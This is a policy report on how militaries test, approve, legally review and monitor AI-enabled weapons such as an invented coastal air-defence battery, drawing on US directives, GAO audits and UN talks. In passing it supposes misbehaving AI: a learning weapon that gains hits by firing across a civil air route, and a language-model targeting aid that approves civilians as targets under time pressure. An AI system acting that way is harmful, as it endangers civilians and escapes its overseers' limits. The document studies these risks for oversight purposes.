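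The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. The classification rules were too broad, the battery lacked some of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

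In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights in the main phase of the war, within reach of up to 60 Patriot units. That gave the units millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With five million chances, an error rate of 1 in a million would produce five errors on average. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and could not explain why nobody had fixed the problem.

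## The decision to field in United States military acquisition

After the trials, officials decide whether to give the system to operating forces. For weapons, the main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bill. That deadline fell in early September, so the Pentagon's directives website may have a later text than the 2023 version described here.

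### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select their own targets. It does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber tools, mines or any autonomous system that is not a weapon. It would therefore not cover the planning tools in the DASH experiments, even though a bad strike plan can kill people.

An autonomous weapon needs senior approval unless its intended use fits an exemption. The exemptions cover:

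- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend a base with people in it, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against equipment such as missiles and drones, when the attack is sudden or massed;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

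Whether the invented coastal battery needs senior approval depends on what it protects. If it defends a base with people in it against sudden raids, it is probably exempt, because an operator can halt it and it fires at aircraft and drones. With the same model and missiles, it needs senior approval if the makers want it to engage any hostile aircraft that passes an empty stretch of coast. A commander who has the exempt version needs specific approval to use it in the second way.

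The exemption for local defence makes military sense because nobody can pick out targets one by one when twenty missiles arrive together. But the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were also supervised air defences. Under this exemption, a successor with a learned classifier could be fielded without either senior review.

Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary acquisition process, and the directive's testing rules apply to them regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Pentagon guidance must require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. A programme that is unsure can ask a Pentagon working group for advice, but it does not have to. A programme avoids two reviews if it finds its own weapon exempt, so someone outside the programme should check its reasoning.

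### The two reviews

Weapons that are not exempt need approval before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for a major programme, and after the preliminary design review for others. Under the directive, fielding includes giving a unit a prototype to use on operations but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. All three officials must approve each time, so any one of them can stop the weapon.

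| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officials | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
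| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, to a standard that fits the consequences of an unintended engagement | Tests assess performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and show that the system can be reprogrammed quickly |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in data, surroundings and use |
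| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The working group supports the three officials. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and test offices and from the Joint Staff. They must be government employees or serving members of the armed forces, which excludes contractors. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees operational testing across the Pentagon, sends a representative to the group but is not one of the approving officials.

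The fielding checklist covers many subjects but sets no pass marks. The officials verify that tests assess the weapon's reliability and effectiveness, but they do not have to find that wrongful engagements are below any particular rate. The directive calls for minimising failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This definition rules out a weapon that never engages anything, but it does not specify the acceptable level. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Until a threshold exists for a given type of weapon, the officials have only the programme's own standard.

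In the review before formal development, the officials must verify that the design and the plan for its use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The review before fielding has no direct counterpart to this item. A learned weapon may not have a finished model at the earlier review, in which case there are no wrongful engagements to count. The counts exist by the later review, but its checklist covers them only through general items on testing and failures. For the coastal battery, the officials should explicitly ask for these counts, with separate figures for airliners and friendly aircraft.

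Under the item on reprogramming, officials must verify that people can change the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. For a learned model this usually means retraining, so the demonstration shows that the developer can produce a new model quickly. Further tests are needed to determine whether the new model is any better.

### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 directive required testing, training and doctrine to ensure that weapons would function as anticipated, whereas the 2023 directive requires these measures to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so. The Pentagon did not make this change throughout, as the 2023 section on testing still opens with "ensure".

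The newer wording is closer to what testing can deliver, because no number of clean trials can ensure that a weapon will never fail.

However, the directive does not define "sufficient". One programme could present 299 clean trials, enough to support a limit of 1 in 100, while another presented 300,000, and both could call their confidence sufficient. The standard is supposed to fit the consequences of an unintended engagement, so the limit should be much stricter beside a civil air route than over a closed firing range. Somebody has to turn that principle into a figure. If the programme agreed the figure with the officials at the earlier review, it could not relax it later to suit the results.

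### Waivers for urgent need

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or any of the three under secretaries can request a waiver. It removes the approvals and their checklists but not the testing required by a separate section of the directive, so a weapon with a waiver still needs developmental and operational tests. However, no senior official has to confirm that the tests took place.

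Congress has asked for more information about the directive in three successive defence acts, which Basumallik and colleagues describe. The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

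Congress can receive notice of a waiver after the weapon has gone into use, so it can question the waiver but not prevent it. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that a waiver could last longer than expected without any new notice. They suggest that Congress require an update whenever the Pentagon extends a waiver, and regular updates on any waiver with no end date.

### What operational testers must do

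The approving officials depend on testers for most of their evidence. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 sets out how operational testers should produce this evidence for systems with AI. Besides the separation of data sets, the manual requires testers to evaluate each model in a system and then the combined result, and to base the amount of testing on the risks to the mission and the users.

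Testers also have to define what makes a test adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and checking whether the test data contain the combinations of features found in real operations. If the coastal test set included attackers at night and attackers from the sea, but none from the sea at night, counting each feature separately would miss the gap.

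Developers sometimes compress a model to fit the onboard computer. Compression can involve rounding the model's parameters, which may push a score across the engage threshold, so the manual tells evaluators to consider the effects of compression. For the coastal battery, the safest course is to repeat the tests with the compressed model on the battery's own computer.

Live fire testing examines whether a system can survive an attack and whether it can do the intended damage. If the system uses AI, the testing must include attacks on the model. Testers corrupt the model's data, feed it deceptive inputs, and query it to see what information an enemy could extract. They must also find out whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, even when it performs outside its expected range, and can react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm.

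These procedures apply to every acquisition route, including special arrangements such as those for missile defence. For programmes on the test office's oversight list, only the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions.

### Models without an operational test procedure

The December 2024 edition of the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". It focuses on supervised learning because that is the most mature area. The Pentagon intends to extend the manual when procedures for the other methods mature, but did not set a date, so testers should check whether a later edition covers them.

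The exclusion depends on how the developer trained the model. The whole manual applies if the coastal model learned from labelled tracks, but not if it learned from simulated raids, even though the missiles and nearby airliners are the same in both cases. In a mixed system, there might be a procedure for the camera model that identifies drones but none for the policy that decides when to fire.

Directive 3000.09 still requires rigorous developmental and operational tests of these weapons, as it does of every weapon with AI. The 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems also gives developmental testers some advice on reinforcement learning. But there is no agreed procedure for operational tests, so each test team has to choose its own measures, and officials who receive two reports cannot easily tell which weapon had the harder test. The Pentagon had a reasonable case for waiting, since a binding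 procedure based on immature methods could give false assurance. The wait matters more now that reinforcement learning has moved from simulators to a real aircraft, the X-62A.

The gap is wider for a planning tool built on a language model. The manual excludes it because it is generative AI, and the directive excludes it because it is not a weapon. The 2026 defence act may close part of this gap. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must develop a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and apply it to its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year within the department, so a tool that helped 200 battle managers plan air strikes would not qualify. Congress also left the Pentagon to set the performance standards. This avoids writing figures into law that would soon be out of date, but it makes progress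 hard to judge.

### The test office after May 2025

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation keeps a list of programmes that the office oversees. The office evaluates whether testing of the autonomous weapons on that list has met the directive's standard. The directive does not provide for an equivalent evaluation by the office of weapons not on the list, so the officials must rely more on the service that wants the weapon.

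In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop work that was redundant or that the law did not require. He estimated that this would save $300 million a year and said that such work was hampering the rapid delivery of the best systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. GAO reported on the results on 30 June 2026, after an audit that began in January.

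According to GAO figures reported by Breaking Defense, the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and the reorganisation left 30. Of the 173 weapons on the oversight list in May 2025, 90 were removed. If no weapons were added and all 30 posts are filled, the number of programmes per civilian employee rose from about 1.6 to about 2.8, so the shorter list did not make up for the loss of staff. Some removals had ordinary causes, such as the cancellation of a programme or the merger of two. In other cases the office decided its oversight was no longer necessary.

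The officers who assess programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, or had some in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare, or both. They warned that weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls" were more likely to reach troops. This warning comes from people inside a shrinking office, and it does not establish that a faulty weapon has already reached troops. It is still plausible, because an officer who knows radar but has never worked on jamming may not notice that a test plan leaves jamming out.

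GAO also asked whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototyping and fielding. This matters for learned systems because that route is likely to suit cheap drones and frequently changing software. GAO raised two practical problems as well: the office depends on a contractor-managed repository of digital test data, and it may need more secure workspace to oversee classified programmes.

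The office could shrink further. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Ten projects and three filled posts

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI contained 64 lines of effort, many of them meant to build the department's ethical principles into every stage of an AI system's life. The plan therefore did not rely solely on a final check before fielding. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examined the department's progress on this work.

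The responsible AI division had authority to fill ten posts, including one for an ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to grow while it was being restructured. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), citing GAO's findings, reports that the division's coordinating council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 and still had no charter. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete.

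GAO also surveyed officials about ten AI projects, each from a different part of the department. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describe the answers, which date from the summer of 2025.

| Question | Answers from ten projects |
|---|---|
| Do any requirements match the responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
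| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Has the team identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Has the component set up, or started to set up, an oversight body? | Nine yes |

The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and GAO warned that the ten it reviewed cannot represent the rest. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, finding that four of the ten teams had not identified risks would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. Finding risks is part of a reviewer's job, so the six teams that had identified some may have been more careful than the other four. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets came from a memo and were not binding rules.

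Two of the written comments are more useful to a reviewer than the totals. The Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much weapons work takes place. The Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. A reviewer without that information can still score a model's outputs but cannot properly examine the finished model.

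The Pentagon agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR.

### The dispute over speed

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 made faster adoption the priority and called for an "AI-first" fighting force. It openly accepted a trade-off, on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Basumallik and colleagues). In June, President Trump also ordered the armed forces and the intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI, as Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

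The argument for speed is that delay can also harm people. While the coastal battery is under review, the base relies on older defences, and a raid that the battery would have stopped may get through. Test results can also go out of date. If an enemy changes its drones every few months, a battery that spends two years in trials may have excellent results only against drones the enemy no longer uses. A rival that accepts more risk could gain a lead that careful testing cannot later make up.

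The opposing argument is that skipping a test leaves the fault in every copy of the model. The fault then appears in combat, when it does more harm and is harder to diagnose. Crews who have seen a battery fire at a friendly aircraft may switch the system off, which wastes the time saved by skipping the test. The 2022 plan was based on a similar idea, that confidence in AI systems would speed up their adoption, and GAO repeated it in October.

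A rough calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Let *t* be the extra months of testing and *d* the deaths expected each month because the system is not in use. Let *q* be the chance that the extra testing leads to the repair of a serious fault, and *h* the deaths that the fault would otherwise cause. Counting only lives, the testing is worthwhile if

qh > td

Suppose three more months of trials would mean two more expected deaths a month at the coastal base, and that the fault would bring down an airliner carrying 150 people. The trials are then worthwhile if they have more than a 4 per cent chance of leading to the fault's repair. In a heavy war with 20 expected deaths a month, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. In peacetime, with one expected death every hundred months, it falls to 0.02 per cent.

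So a general rule that speed outweighs caution, or the reverse, is hard to defend. Which matters more depends on how soon the weapon will be needed and how likely it is to have a serious fault, and officials can estimate that likelihood only if someone competent has looked for faults. The calculation also leaves out military advantage, which advocates of speed consider the main point, and damage to relations with allies or neutral countries, which could be severe after the loss of an airliner.

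The authority could reduce the delay from a review without giving up the review. It could field the battery for use only while the air route is closed and continue the trials for wider use. It could also pay for more testers. Cutting the number of testers does not necessarily make reviews faster, because an officer with twice as many programmes may take longer over each or examine each less closely.

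Congress has already required one comparison of this kind. Under the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must weigh the drawbacks of slower development against the benefit of lower risk when it develops security rules for companies that supply it with AI. Given the tone of the January strategy, Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the analysis will be rigorous unless Congress presses for it.

### Proposals in the 2027 defence bill

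Congress could also write the review into law. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

The Senate committee's version goes further on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, it would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and add criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

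The records and the incident reports would help reviewers most. Reviewers could use the records to trace errors in service as they do in trials. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more data. If operators of the coastal battery cancelled forty engage outputs for airliners in a year, a reviewer of the next version would want to know about every one.

The committee would also make the test office responsible for ensuring that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive enemies. That wording closely follows the directive's section on testing, so it would bring back the promise to "ensure" performance, which the Pentagon had partly dropped in 2023. The office has lost most of its civilian staff, so without money for testers, the added work could lead to more sign-offs without enough test evidence to support them.

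The House version would require less. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, compared with the 90 days in the president's memorandum. The new policy would have to keep commanders responsible for the use of force and include a way to identify who authorised, supervised and ended it.

Putting the review into law would stop a defence secretary from abolishing it unilaterally, but Congress might write rules for today's methods that do not suit later ones. Basumallik and colleagues suggest an expiry date one or two years ahead, which would force Congress to reconsider the rules. They also note that the Senate text does not directly address the waiver for urgent need, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still use it. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges legislators to include strong safeguards in the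 final act.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill text from December, has sections on the test office's deputy directors, a repository for test data and an alternative testing route for selected programmes. The repository could help with the problem GAO raised about relying on a contractor, depending on who controls the repository and whether testers of classified systems can use it.

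The Pentagon is changing who manages autonomous weapons. In July Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In the autumn he proposed a separate command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the next steps towards it. Under the 2023 directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies submit weapons for senior review. The directive predates both the portfolio manager and the new command, so its next version should specify who submits the weapons they manage.

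## Legal review, later changes and human judgement in use

Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every weapon the department acquires, including weapons exempt from senior approval. Most other states have a similar duty by treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges each party that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own reviews began before the treaty.

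Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state. It doesn't specify who should carry out the review, which tests it requires or whether anyone else may read the result. Only a few states are known to conduct such reviews.

### What the lawyers must decide

Lawyers begin with the weapon itself. They check whether a treaty bans it, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether it would cause suffering that serves no military purpose. They also ask whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim it at a particular military target or limit its effects. Parties to the protocol must also consider severe and lasting damage to the environment. The coastal battery fires ordinary missiles, so it would probably pass all these tests.

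A review of a rifle can stop there, because the soldier who later fires it has to apply targeting law. In the coastal battery, the decision model does part of the soldier's work, so the lawyers also have to determine, using test evidence, whether the state could obey targeting law while relying on the model's outputs.

| What the lawyers must decide | Evidence from the coastal battery's trials |
|---|---|
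| Whether it can distinguish military targets from civilian aircraft | Wrongful engagements of civil aircraft, for the mix of traffic on that coast |
| Whether the force can do everything feasible to verify a target | How long the identification receiver takes, and whether the software waits for it |
| Whether civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain | Where missiles and debris fall |
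| Whether somebody can cancel an attack | Time from engage output to launch, and how often operators stop a planted error |

The engineers' error count needs sorting before lawyers can use it. Shooting down a returning friendly fighter by mistake is a wrongful engagement, but the fighter is not a civilian aircraft, and the mistake does not normally break the law of war. A weapon could therefore pass its legal review and still seriously endanger its own side.

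The law does not specify an acceptable failure rate. Its standards were written for people, and they vary. An international tribunal has spoken of "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, while at least two states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty". Some lawyers would want a machine to do at least as well as a trained operator, which means testing crews on the same tracks as the model.

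Whatever the standard, the result depends on where the weapon is used. In the earlier example of mostly harmless traffic, just over half of the coastal model's engage outputs were wrong, so a commander could hardly form a reasonable belief from such an output alone. If the air route were closed, the same output would be much stronger evidence. Lawyers can therefore approve the battery on condition that the route is closed, and reject it for use beside open civil traffic.

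### Behaviour that nobody can foresee

The lawyers must reach their conclusion before the weapon is used, but tests cannot show how a learned model will treat kinds of aircraft that were not tested. In the earlier example, the rate of wrongful engagements could therefore be anywhere from about 0.1 to 5.1 per cent.

Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, points out that this uncertainty affects the use of a system as well as its review. A commander's legal assessment when switching on a system can soon become obsolete if the system does something unexpected. Precautions also become less effective, because people can't guard against a consequence they have no reason to expect.

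The law of war doesn't demand certainty, however. Artillery shells scatter, but armies use them lawfully because they have measured the scatter and can keep civilians outside it. The lawyers need a similar limit for the model. Narrower conditions of use and a monitor for unfamiliar aircraft can provide one, but only if the actual traffic on the day resembles what the reviewers assumed.

### British and Australian practice

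In Britain, military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence's think tank, carry out the Article 36 reviews. They consider likely developments in the law as well as current law, which makes sense for a weapon that may stay in service for thirty years. The ministry published an account of their method in 2016.

The ministry added rules for AI in November 2024 with Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Each defence organisation has to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams have to assess ethical risks and manage a system's dependability throughout its life. The rules cover AI across defence, so they would apply to a tool that plans air strikes, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 would not. Both documents leave the acceptable failure rate to be decided case by case.

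Australia described its Article 36 process in a 2018 paper for UN talks, and in 2019 it set out a wider "system of control" for autonomous weapons. Legal review is one stage of that system, which also includes design, testing, training, limits for each mission and an evaluation afterwards. A lawyer can therefore approve a weapon that would be unlawful without the later controls.

The risk is that people at each stage rely on those at another to catch a fault. The lawyers might clear the coastal battery because they expect commanders to close the air route, while a commander leaves the route open because the battery has passed its legal review. The legal approval should therefore state that the battery may be used only when the air route is closed. Outsiders can read about both countries' procedures but seldom see a completed review, so it is hard to tell how strictly either country applies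 those procedures.

### When an approval lapses

An approval covers one version of a system in its stated operating conditions, and either can change. Developers may retrain the model or connect it to a new radar, and commanders may move the system to another coast. Conditions can also change when nobody has altered or moved the system, for instance when an airline opens a new route or an enemy buys a different drone.

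Directive 3000.09 requires tests of any change made after initial operational testing, to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. The system must also be tested again if its operating state changes, including through machine learning. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if it differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. Under the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), states should similarly review any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects.

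Words such as "substantially" and "significant" are hard to apply to a learned model because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Retraining on new data can change every parameter without altering a line of code. Lowering the engage threshold changes only one number but could multiply wrongful engagements. The term "operating state" is no clearer. In conventional software it might mean standby, tracking or firing, and a retrained model could keep all three modes but fire at different aircraft.

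Measuring the change in outputs is more useful. Engineers can replay recorded tracks through the approved version and the new one, then count the differences. They should always compare the new version with the last one that had a full review. Otherwise, if the rule allowed changes to fewer than 1 per cent of outputs without a review, ten successive updates that each changed 0.9 per cent could together change 9 per cent without triggering one. The kind of change also matters, since one new output to engage an airliner deserves more attention than a hundred new outputs to hold fire on birds.

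In drift, the traffic changes while the model stays the same, so the force has no second version to compare and has to monitor the traffic. Suppose the monitor at the coastal battery flags 1 per cent of familiar aircraft as unfamiliar. With 3,000 civil aircraft a month, it should flag about 30. If it flags 60, the traffic has probably moved away from the test data, and the authority can suspend automatic fire before anything goes wrong.

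An alarm based on counting errors is slower. A model at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would make an average of three wrongful engage outputs a month. If the authority suspended approval at seven in a month, it would suspend a battery at that limit in about 3 per cent of months, and one with three times the permitted rate in about 79 per cent. By then, seven aircraft would have depended on the operator to cancel the shot. Neither alarm would provide much information about a new enemy drone that does not appear until the war starts, which is a good reason to give every approval an expiry date.

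### How much to test again

After a change, reviewers can keep the evidence that does not depend on the part that changed and repeat the other trials. Repeating every trial after every change would stop most updates, including ones that fix dangerous faults.

| Change | Evidence that may still hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New launch software, same model | Scores for the model's outputs | Hardware-in-the-loop and live trials |
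| New radar, same model | Proofs about the model, if the measurements are correct | Output scoring with tracks from the new radar, and system trials |
| New coast, same system | Tests of the connections between components | Output scoring with local traffic and weather, and the legal review of conditions |
| Retrained model, same equipment | Tests of the equipment itself | All tests and proofs for the model, then system trials and a legal check of its errors |

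Repeating only part of the review for a retrained model saves less work than it seems to. Suppose the new model gives the same outputs as the approved one on 2,995 fresh, representative tracks of harmless aircraft. Reviewers can then use the zero-failure rule to say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such outputs have changed. But the approved model might have a failure rate of almost 1 in 1,000, so the two results together support only a limit of 2 in 1,000 on the new model's failure rate, with 90 per cent confidence. If the reviewers had checked the new model's outputs on the same tracks directly and found no errors, they could have supported a limit of 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

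The comparison is still useful because it shows which aircraft the new model treats differently, so people can look at those first. Fresh tracks are slow to collect, so a programme that expects frequent updates should keep recording traffic after fielding and withhold the new tracks from the developers.

### Weapons that learn in use

This scheme fails if the weapon keeps learning in service, since its model may change every week. Further legal reviews in the field are a widely supported answer, but Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield. If lawyers review only what a weapon has already learned, it may have been fighting for weeks in a form that nobody reviewed.

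Field reviews can therefore satisfy Article 36 only if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review, and the lawyers are sufficiently sure that it will learn nothing beyond that. If they can't be, the state has to restrict the learning or review the weapon more often. The greater the legal risk from what the weapon might learn, the tighter the limits on its learning and on the time between reviews must be.

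Some learning need not trigger another legal review. If the coastal battery learned to aim slightly further ahead of a fast drone, it would be pursuing the same goal by a better method, with no added danger to civilians. But if it learned to bring down more attackers by firing earlier, across the air route, the danger to civilians would increase and lawyers would have to review it again, even though the goal was unchanged. The developers need to build this distinction into the learner as a constraint, because a reward based only on hits does not penalise added danger to civilians.

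One way to limit the effect of later learning is to keep the approved model as a gate. The battery would fire only if both the frozen model and the learning copy gave an engage output. The copy could then only remove engage outputs, so in the same traffic the battery would have no more wrongful ones than the approved model alone. William Boothby, a British authority on weapons law, makes a similar distinction. He sees no legal objection to a system that learns to recognise civilians more reliably, but would not accept one that loosens its own constraints. With the gate, the battery could miss more threats, and it could not learn to fire at a new type of drone.

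Learning in the field also adds to the work of review. If ten batteries learn separately, they become ten different weapons, and lawyers and engineers need access to each one, possibly during a war. It would usually be easier to collect the data centrally, retrain one model and approve that. The UN experts' draft would also limit learning in the field. It would have states ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

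### Repeated assessment

Frozen models also need some later assessment, because use in the field reveals faults that testing missed. Kwik gives two invented examples. In the first, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation. The developers had tested the drones on people in typical local dress, but a traditional clothing pattern causes an error when filmed from a certain angle. Several platoons report similar incidents. In the second, officers under pressure type urgent requests into a language model that helps them analyse targets. The urgency leads the model to put speed before accuracy, and it approves civilians as targets.

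Kwik accepts that the first deaths in each case may be genuine accidents, but criticises what happens next. He proposes repeated reviews of the system that include reports from the field, and assessment during deployment, so that commanders learn of new faults and respond to them. He offers this as good practice and doesn't claim that the law already fully requires it, though he argues that the spirit of the law of war obliges forces to take feasible steps to prevent a repetition once they could know of the risk.

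The benefit of passing on error reports depends on how quickly they lead to the drones being grounded. Suppose ten platoons fly the drones for 30 days, and each has a 2 per cent chance a day of a fatal error. If nobody passes on the reports, the expected number of errors is six. If all the drones are grounded two days after the first report, the expected number falls to about 1.5. If grounding them takes two weeks, it is nearly four.

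Somebody also has to notice the error. In the second example, the officers did not know anything was wrong until a non-governmental organisation published a report a month later. A force that relied on its own crews to report accidents would have learned nothing in that time. A force therefore needs a channel for outside reports, and logs detailed enough to show that the wording of a request had affected the answer. Repeated assessment also can't help the first victims, so it doesn't justify a weak review before fielding.

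### Certification or control during use

A more basic dispute than how to approve a weapon is whether any approval in advance can replace a person's judgement in each attack.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued for advance approval in a 2019 article that contrasted "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". She considers the first idea too vague to guide designers, and notes that people under stress and short of time often make bad targeting decisions. She would focus on rigorously certifying what the weapon can do. The Patriot shootings of 2003 give her argument some support, since a crew with about a minute to decide did not correct the machine's error.

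The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants human control during use. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports requirements for testing and predictability as a means of making that control meaningful. The ICRC also wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one when they get off, so a weapon set to attack the bus might strike after they have left. Certifying the weapon before use could not prevent that error, because the weapon would have identified the bus correctly.

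This kind of control doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The experts' draft lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who have written on the law and ethics of these weapons, go further and propose that a person choose each target by default, with any exceptions agreed by states. The coastal battery, whose operator only has time to veto a shot, might qualify for an exception because it defends against missiles and drones.

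Supporters of human control over autonomous weapons want a person involved for three reasons: to prevent a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, to keep somebody accountable, and to leave decisions about life and death to a moral agent. Only the first reason depends on how often the machine fails. Someone who accepts the other two would still object to a weapon that had completed 300,000 trials without a failure, so better testing will not settle this part of the dispute.

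Others believe that weapons may comply with the law better if a human does not have to approve each attack. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine feels no fear or anger and, unlike a soldier, does not need to shoot first to protect itself. A machine that learns might also improve with experience, and an operator who must approve each shot can make a good decision worse.

The earlier formula for a model and its operator shows when that happens. Suppose the operator corrects half of the model's errors and wrongly overrules 2 per cent of its correct outputs.

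| Aircraft | Model alone | Model with operator |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 99% correct | 97.5% correct |
| Unfamiliar kinds | 60% correct | 78.8% correct |

The operator introduces more errors than he removes on familiar aircraft, which is consistent with Arkin's argument, but he helps a great deal on unfamiliar ones. Certification could not cover the unfamiliar cases, so Cummings's proposal is weakest where a person is most useful. The figures depend on the operator having enough time and information to catch half the errors. He might catch hardly any if he had only five seconds and the same radar picture as the model.

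The claim that a learning weapon will comply better has a more severe version of the weakness that certification has, because good results describe the model only as it was before its latest change. Limits on area, time and targets protect best against surprises because they reduce the number of unfamiliar cases, whether or not anyone can recognise them.

Advance approval can reasonably replace a decision on each shot when drones arrive too fast for people to judge each one and the tests covered that kind of traffic. It cannot replace the commander's decision to switch the battery on, because someone has to check on the day for recent changes, such as a new ceasefire.

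### The 2026 UN talks

States have discussed these questions for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, the treaty's expert group drafted elements of a possible agreement without settling whether it would be binding.

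The December 2025 draft said that states "should" conduct legal reviews and should test weapons, including by realistic simulation, so that people understand their capabilities and limits. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) called for the text to become a legally binding instrument. By July the draft was more demanding. According to the ICRC, it called for tests in realistic and variable environments and for targeting functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. It also banned the use of a weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires.

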